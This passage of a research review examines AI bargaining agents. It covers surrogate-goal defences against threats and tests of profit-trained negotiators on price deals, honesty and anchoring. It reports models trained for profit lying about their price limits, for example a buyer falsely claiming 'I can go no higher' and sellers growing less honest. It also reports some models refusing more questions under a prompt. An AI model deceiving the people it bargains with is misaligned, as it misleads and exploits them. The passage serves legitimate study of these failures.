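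The reported results don't show whether the trained response would persist if a threat were veiled or came halfway through a long negotiation. The dataset can produce subtle, calm and aggressive versions of its threats, and versions in which the threatener argues that burning money matters, but the reported results include none of these. This is a notable omission because untrained models can react strongly to changes in a story.

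One experiment made the test threats differ somewhat more from the training threats. Its 69 training scenarios all had ordinary threats that would be immoral to carry out, for example because they involved lies or physical harm. The 32 test scenarios had threats that would do only economic damage. The discussion of the results covers fine-tuning as a whole, not whether this model did worse than the others. Even a good result would be limited evidence that the training carries over, because the surrogate threat was the same in training and testing.

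The prompts' designers had probably seen the scenarios used to test them. Oesterheld and colleagues read the models' reasoning and revised the prompts to correct common mistakes. For example, some models had taken "burning money" to mean wasting it, and so gave in to some pointless threats. If the team read responses to the same 101 scenarios, the scaffold's results may partly reflect fixes specific to those scenarios, as may have happened with practice scenarios in the Concordia contest.

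### Keeping the response out of other situations

A model can learn the right response to surrogate threats for the wrong reason. It might learn to take even silly threats seriously, or that burning money is always bad. Either rule could make it give in to ScamCo's threat to burn money, so the team needed tests without surrogate threats to detect these rules.

Pointless threats test whether a model has started to take every threat seriously. The fine-tuned models generally did well on them, but their training had included pointless threats with refusal as the correct answer. The results are therefore evidence that the models learned to refuse such threats and did so in new stories, but little evidence of how they would handle kinds of situations that the training left out.

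The better test of unwanted spread is a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 950 of them the fire would be an accident, and in 266 someone plans to burn the money, often as performance art. The agent chooses whether to prevent the fire. Doing so is sometimes sensible even without a threat, so the team compared each model's choices before and after the change instead of judging which choice was right.

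Here the fine-tuned models changed by about 9%, roughly twice as much as the scaffold at its worst. Their training included no money burning outside threats, so it had not taught them to limit the new response to threats. The team also gave these models the simple prompt, which may account for part of the change. Adding scenes of accidental fires to the training data, as the team did with pointless threats, might reduce this side effect, but the test would then need another kind of situation that was not in the training data.

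A 9% change means that training for something else altered roughly nine in a hundred decisions about saving money from burning. The measure counts changes in either direction, so some models may have tried to save the money less often. The practical effect is small with this surrogate goal, since people rarely burn banknotes. The same rate of change would matter more if the surrogate goal concerned something common, such as a competitor losing customers.

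The team also ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness, which are less similar to the training situations. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on the results. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the simple prompt, apparently because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did no worse on the ability tests. With the simple prompt, however, GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about personality and values. The side effects of fine-tuning appeared only in situations that resembled the training, so a developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed them.

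The scaffold is designed to limit spread. When a text contains no threat to burn money, the model answers it as it normally would, unless the first step wrongly detects one. Mistakes are most likely in borderline cases, such as a joke about burning money or a threat to burn someone else's money. The team's prompt tells the model to ignore threats involving other people's money, but few of the main test scenarios are borderline.

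### A threatener who doesn't know or doesn't believe

All of these tests measure only the agent's response to threats. The threats were fixed texts, so no threatener ever decided whether to switch from real harm to burning money. The main objection to surrogate goals is that a threatener might not switch. If Alice hasn't heard of the surrogate goal, for example, she will threaten Bob with advertisements as before.

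Alice might also have heard of the goal but suspect that Bob is faking it. If he only pretended that his agent minded the burning, she would switch to a harmless threat, the agent would ignore it, and Bob would lose nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that the goal works only if it is credible. The goal might be easier to prove with a scaffold than with fine-tuning, because Bob could show Alice the code and prompts, while reading a model's weights reveals little. She would still need to know that he runs that code.

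Bob loses less if Alice doesn't believe in his surrogate goal than if she doesn't believe a promise never to give in. If she doesn't believe the promise and threatens him anyway, he loses $400 every time. If she doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, he loses $225 on average, as he would have without it. This depends on the agent responding to ordinary threats as it did before, so the team measured those responses. Oesterheld and colleagues considered making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, so that Alice would prefer the surrogate one, but this would change how the agent treats threateners who ignore the surrogate goal.

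DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) offers a reply to the problem of doubt. Bob can compensate Alice for the risk that the goal isn't real by making the surrogate threat cheaper for her than an equally effective ordinary one. For example, the agent could respond to a threat to burn $50 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements.

If Alice were certain that the goal was real, she would then gain 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 50 = $90 on average, compared with $75 from the advertisements. If it were fake, she would burn $50 for nothing. She should switch if she is at least 89% sure that it is real. Without the discount, she would have to be completely certain. Even if the surrogate threat cost her almost nothing, she would have to be at least 71% sure, so she would still need evidence that the goal is real.

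The discount also makes threats more attractive. At $50, Alice profits from a threat if the agent gives in more than 25% of the time, compared with 40% at $100. A large discount would therefore bring back the problem of an agent that gives too much weight to the burning. DiGiovanni expects a very small discount to increase demands only very slightly.

Bob may not know how large a discount to offer, because usually neither side knows exactly how attractive the two threats are relative to each other. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* raises this problem, noting that the threatener may have private information about her costs. If Alice owned a newspaper and could run the advertisements for $40, threatening to run them would earn her $93 on average. She would then prefer that threat to threatening to burn $50, even if she had no doubts about the goal.

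### What researchers plan to measure next

DiGiovanni's agenda concerns *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain, such as surrogate goals, that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The planned evaluations would test whether current models make or recommend commitments that rule out such changes later, fail to suggest one when it is clearly advisable, or misunderstand the idea after reading an explanation. They would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents.

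These evaluations would measure whether models understand and choose such arrangements, but not whether an installed surrogate goal still works against unfamiliar threats. DiGiovanni also writes that it is unclear how well evidence from current systems will apply to future ones. The agenda focuses on narrow failures partly because broader changes to how models bargain could have large, harmful side effects.

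Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a test closer to real bargaining, which would measure how much other agents can extract from an agent with each kind of threat. In their existing scenarios, an agent can only give in or refuse. But David might also pay for favourable publicity to counter the rumours, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be. The proposed test would include an active threatener, and if she could choose between the two threats, it would also show whether she switches to the harmless one.

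## Price bargainers facing unseen and hostile counterparts

Oesterheld and colleagues' agents could only give in or refuse. Agents that bargain over a price exchange offers for several rounds with a partner who also wants a good deal, and researchers often test them on products and partners held out of training. But researchers usually train these agents for profit. In the two price games of *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), for example, the reward is the share of the bargaining range that the agent captures. These tests can show whether bargaining skill carries over to new partners, which is a different question from whether conciliation does.

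### A buyer trained to pay as little as possible

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained an open Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy products from a seller played by an untrained copy of the same model. (This is not the team behind *The Memory Curse*.) The products came from Amazon listings, 802 for training and 128 held out. Both sides see the list price, but only the buyer knows its budget *B* and only the seller knows its cost *C*. They have six rounds to agree on a price *P*, and the buyer's reward is

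R = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

with a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1. The buyer gets 1 if it pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it pays its whole budget. It also gets 0 if there is no deal, and −1 if it ever offers more than its budget. For some products the cost is higher than the budget, so the buyer does best to walk away.

The penalty for overspending matters. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model less selective about the deals it accepted. The researchers attribute this to a reward that gave 0 both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a bad deal. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' buyer made offers above its budget in 10% of negotiations before training and 0.1% afterwards.

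One held-out product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so any price between them would benefit both. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56, told the seller this was its maximum, and got a deal. The trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and wrote "I can go no higher". The seller accepted $30.

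Both deals produced a joint gain of $32.76. The untrained buyer left all of it to the seller, while the trained buyer took $26, for a reward of 0.79. An even split would have meant a price of $39.62. The trained buyer falsely claimed that it could go no higher when it had $26 left in its budget.

Training took 60 updates, each using 512 negotiations. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and many sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. Later it lowered them again, but kept the seller talking longer and still closed about 90% of its deals.

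### New sellers and hostile sellers

The team then tested the buyer on the held-out products with five kinds of seller. One was the model from training with its usual instructions, and another was OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, which the buyer had never bargained with. For the other three, the team added a paragraph to the seller's instructions telling it to beg desperately for a better price, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer.

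The table compares the trained buyer with an untrained GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role. The gains are shares of the bargaining range, averaged over all negotiations. The seller's gain is the deal rate minus the buyer's reward. This gain is approximate because the reward includes a few penalties.

| Seller | Buyer | Deals (%) | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from training | Trained | 92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
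| Model from training | GPT-5.4 | 92 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trained | 75 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Begging | Trained | 77 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Begging | GPT-5.4 | 89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Insulting | Trained | 73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Insulting | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Unyielding | Trained | 40 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Unyielding | GPT-5.4 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 with every seller. Both buyers' rewards halved with the GPT-5.4 seller, so the trained buyer kept its advantage with an unfamiliar and tougher partner. The size of its lead with insulting and unyielding sellers is uncertain because Liu and colleagues published two sets of rewards for GPT-5.4. The table uses the higher set, which comes with deal rates. In the lower set, GPT-5.4 earned 0.13 from insulting sellers and nothing from unyielding ones.

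This is good evidence that a bargaining skill transferred to new products, a new model and hostile sellers, but not that conciliation did, because nobody had trained the buyer to be conciliatory and the reward did not include the seller's gain.

### Measures that would show conciliation

A test of whether a bargainer is conciliatory would need at least four measures:

- *Deal rate*: how often the two sides agree when some deal would suit both. An agent that gives in to everything also has a high deal rate, so this measure is not enough by itself.
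- *Joint surplus*: the two sides' gains added together. If they bargain only over a price, it is the same for every deal, as with the apples in Fruitville. If they also bargain over delivery and warranty, a seller who can deliver early at little cost can trade that for a higher price, and both can gain.
- *Sharing*: how much of the joint surplus each side gets.
- *Honesty*: whether what the agent tells its partner is true, especially about its own limits.

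By the first three measures, the trained buyer gained at its partners' expense. With the seller from training, it closed as many deals as GPT-5.4 did, so its extra gain came entirely out of the seller's share. With the GPT-5.4 seller, its deal rate was 16 percentage points lower, so some possible gains went to neither side.

The buyer also left the least to the begging seller, about 9% of the gain on each deal, compared with 17% for the seller from training. The desperate seller was easier to beat, so "hostile" is a poor description of that test, which measured whether the buyer would resist an emotional appeal. A conciliatory buyer might reasonably have offered such a seller more.

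The unyielding seller is the exception. The trained buyer closed 40% of deals with it, while GPT-5.4 closed 7%, so both sides gained more, though the seller got over two thirds of the gain. The buyer conceded to a stubborn partner instead of walking away, as a conciliatory agent might, but the reward also explains this, since a small gain beats the 0 for no deal. To tell whether the buyer favors agreement or only its own gain, a tester would need cases that separate the two, such as a choice between two deals that are equally good for the buyer but not for the seller.

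### Honesty after training for profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured honesty, which Liu and colleagues did not. They measured it before and after training Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family as Liu and colleagues' model, to make a profit. A buyer and a seller bargain over a cheap item such as rice or salt. In each round, both send a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Each side has a private limit, the worst price it should accept, and the experimenters vary who knows the other's limit.

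A separate model, GPT-5.2, could see both limits as it read each conversation. It rated honesty from 0 (lies outright about its limit) to 4 (helps the partner even against its own interest). A score of 2 means the agent withholds information without misleading anyone. It also rated *credulity*, how far an agent trusts claims it can't check, on a similar scale.

Even without training, five commercial and open models averaged well below 2 for honesty when they knew the partner's limit and the partner didn't know theirs. Their average honesty ranged from 1.11 to about 1.36, but their average gains were almost identical, so the less honest models did not gain noticeably more.

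Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer or as a seller against a frozen partner. The agent's reward was its own share of the surplus. They used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each update in different ways. During training, the agent always knew its partner's price limit, but the partner didn't know the agent's. The table shows changes from the untrained model, with the price change given as a share of the gap between the two price limits.

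| Trained role | Method | Change in price | Change in honesty, as in training | Change in honesty, neither side knows the other's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 | −0.74 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 | −0.85 |

Each trained role won better prices and became less honest, even though the reward had no term for lying. The drop in honesty carried over to a condition outside training, in which neither side knew the other's limit, and for sellers it was larger there.

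The CISPO seller pushed the average deal price above what the untrained buyer should have accepted, so buyers lost money on average. Its deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower than the untrained seller's, while the GRPO seller's was 13 points lower.

The researchers asked whether training agents for profit would make them less trusting. Trained sellers did trust buyers less, by 0.26 to 0.65 points, but trained buyers became slightly more trusting, by about 0.11 points, when neither side knew the other's limit.

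They also trained one model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour instead of settling at an even split, and the pair closed fewer deals. When at least one side lacked information, their combined gain fell by up to 0.14. This resembles the greedy play that ordinary reinforcement learning produced in Piche and colleagues' games.

In one example, the buyer's limit for a bag of salt was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. The untrained model, playing both roles, offered $6.17 as buyer and asked $5.50 as seller, and the deal closed at $5.84. After self-play training, the buyer offered $5.50 and the seller asked $7.00. They traded in the next round at $6.50, and the buyer lost 33 cents. The messages hardly changed, and the trained seller still wrote that it wanted a fair price for both parties. As with Maeve's apples in the Concordia contest, someone who read only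 the messages would have thought the seller conciliatory.

The judge gave the trained seller an honesty score of 0 in that example and the untrained one 2, although the trained seller's opening message made no claim about its limit. The judge may have treated a high asking price as a lie, so some of the measured dishonesty may just be harder bargaining. It also rated the untrained, frozen sellers about 0.1 less honest when they faced the CISPO buyer, so changes of that size may not be due to training. The larger drops are harder to dismiss, but they come from one small model with its reasoning switched off, bargaining over ten cheap goods.

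Agents don't seem to need to lie to negotiate well. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that scores deception separately from negotiation outcomes, reports that Grok 4 negotiated competitively with a lie rate of about 11%, compared with about 34% for GPT-5.2 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer could therefore penalize false claims in the reward without necessarily giving up much profit, but would need a better way to detect lies than asking prices.

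### The pull of the first offer

The trained buyer's $10 opening offer for the cologne is an attempt to use *anchoring*, the tendency of later numbers to move towards the first one. Anchoring affects people and seems to affect language models strongly.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), two copies of an untrained Qwen3 model negotiated the sale of a car. They had to settle ten terms, including the price, colour, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term counted towards its score. An agent whose score depends heavily on the price should give way on the colour in return for a better price, so the weights should help predict the final price.

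In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the agents' price weights predicted the final price only weakly, while the opening price predicted it strongly. The experimenters didn't set the opening prices at random, so something else could have influenced both the opening and the final price. The price weights are unlikely to be that influence, because they would then have predicted the final price better.

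When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The models' written reasoning showed that they had usually understood the other side's priorities, but the seller used that knowledge to please the buyer without asking for enough in return. A prompt requiring both agents to state, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return did not bring deals closer to the best available. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

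Conciliation depends on using what one knows about the partner to find a deal that suits both sides. An agent can give way on everything the partner wants and still miss trades that would have made both better off.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a related pattern in their untrained models. When a seller knows the buyer's limit and the buyer doesn't know the seller's, game theory predicts that the seller will get most of the gain. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, the seller got 29% and the buyer 70%. The researchers explain that the uninformed side opens with an extreme offer and the informed side concedes towards it.

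These results suggest a simpler explanation for why Liu and colleagues' buyer did well with new sellers. A buyer can learn to open very low without learning anything about its partner. This habit would work for any product and with any seller whose price shifts toward the first offer, so the transfer may depend on a weakness that many language models share, though the buyer also learned when to raise its offer. To measure how much the low opening helps, researchers could give the trained and untrained buyers the same randomly chosen first offer and compare the prices they reach.

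### Gains that depend on the partner

A trained bargainer may also learn the weaknesses of particular partners. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 models to sell contracts with seven to ten terms. The sellers trained against two OpenAI models as buyers and were tested against GPT-5.6-Terra, a later OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

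One version of the smallest model was trained at ten times the usual learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Its average score rose by 0.05, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. It scored 0.175 higher against the OpenAI buyer than against Claude, while the gap for the other versions of that size was between 0.03 and 0.08. Most of its improvement therefore appeared against the OpenAI buyer, which is from the same family as its training partners. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and most contained stray fragments of its formatted offers. An average over both buyers would not show the gap between them or these faults in its messages.

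The researchers also held out a whole type of sale, used cars, from training. Only two of their eight main training runs produced a gain there distinguishable from zero. This test had 128 negotiations per model, which may have been too few to detect small gains.

The untrained sellers rarely named specific terms in their first message. After training at three times the usual learning rate, the two largest models did so in 77% and almost 100% of negotiations, and the terms were very favourable to themselves. This is consistent with anchoring, but Tabacof and Joglekar say they can't tell whether the openings caused the higher scores.

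Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller against three copies of the buyer that Liu and colleagues had trained earlier. The seller bargains with each copy in a separate conversation and can sell to only one. It has too few messages to talk to all of them at length, so it must find out which has the largest budget. On held-out products under the training conditions, 99.5% of its sales went to the buyer with the largest budget, and it closed more deals than any untrained model.

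A harder test raised the number of buyers to five, drew their budgets differently and let them choose their own opening offers. The seller still earned the highest reward, but it closed only 71% of its deals, compared with 88% to 96% for most of the larger untrained models. The share of its deals that went to the richest buyer also fell to 71%. For GPT-5.1 without reasoning, that share was 69%, even though it talked to barely more than one buyer per sale, because the highest opening offer usually came from the richest buyer.

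The team describes these buyers as a diverse pool, but they were all versions of one buyer, saved at three points in a single training run. The test varied the market much more than the partners. And since the reward again ignored the buyers' gains, the seller had no reason to avoid losing deals that would have benefited the buyer.

### Self-play agents meet people

All the partners so far were language models. The earlier *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested trained negotiators with people and also varied how far the players' goals agreed. It used Deal or No Deal, in which two players discuss how to divide a set of items that each values differently. The game resembles Split No-Comm, except that the players can talk and can't see each other's values.

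The scoring can make the players' goals shared or opposed. Suppose a division is worth 7 points to one player and 5 to the other. Their goals are fully shared if both score the total of 12, and fully opposed if each scores its own points minus the other's, which gives +2 and −2. If each player scores just its own points, the game is in between, or mixed-motive.

The team trained models for each type of goal using *filtered behaviour cloning*. Over several rounds, they had the model play many games against itself, then fine-tuned it to imitate the games that went well. The trained models scored 14 to 17 times as much as the original ones in self-play. With people, they scored 2.5 to 6 times as much, with gains under both shared and competing goals.

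The gains were much smaller with people than in self-play, perhaps because the models had partly settled on conventions of their own, as the agents with the green squares did. The multiples are also a poor measure of how good the agents were, because a model that seldom completes a valid deal can multiply its score many times just by learning to finish the game, which would help it with any partner.

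Among these bargaining studies, the gains under shared goals come closest to showing that a conciliatory skill carries over to people, since a player with a shared score has to find out what the other one values. But a partner who shares the agent's score, like a cook in Overcooked, can't gain by exploiting the agent. To test conciliation, researchers could train a model with a shared score, pair it with people who are paid only for their own items, and record how often they reach a deal, what each side gets and whether the model tells the truth about its values.
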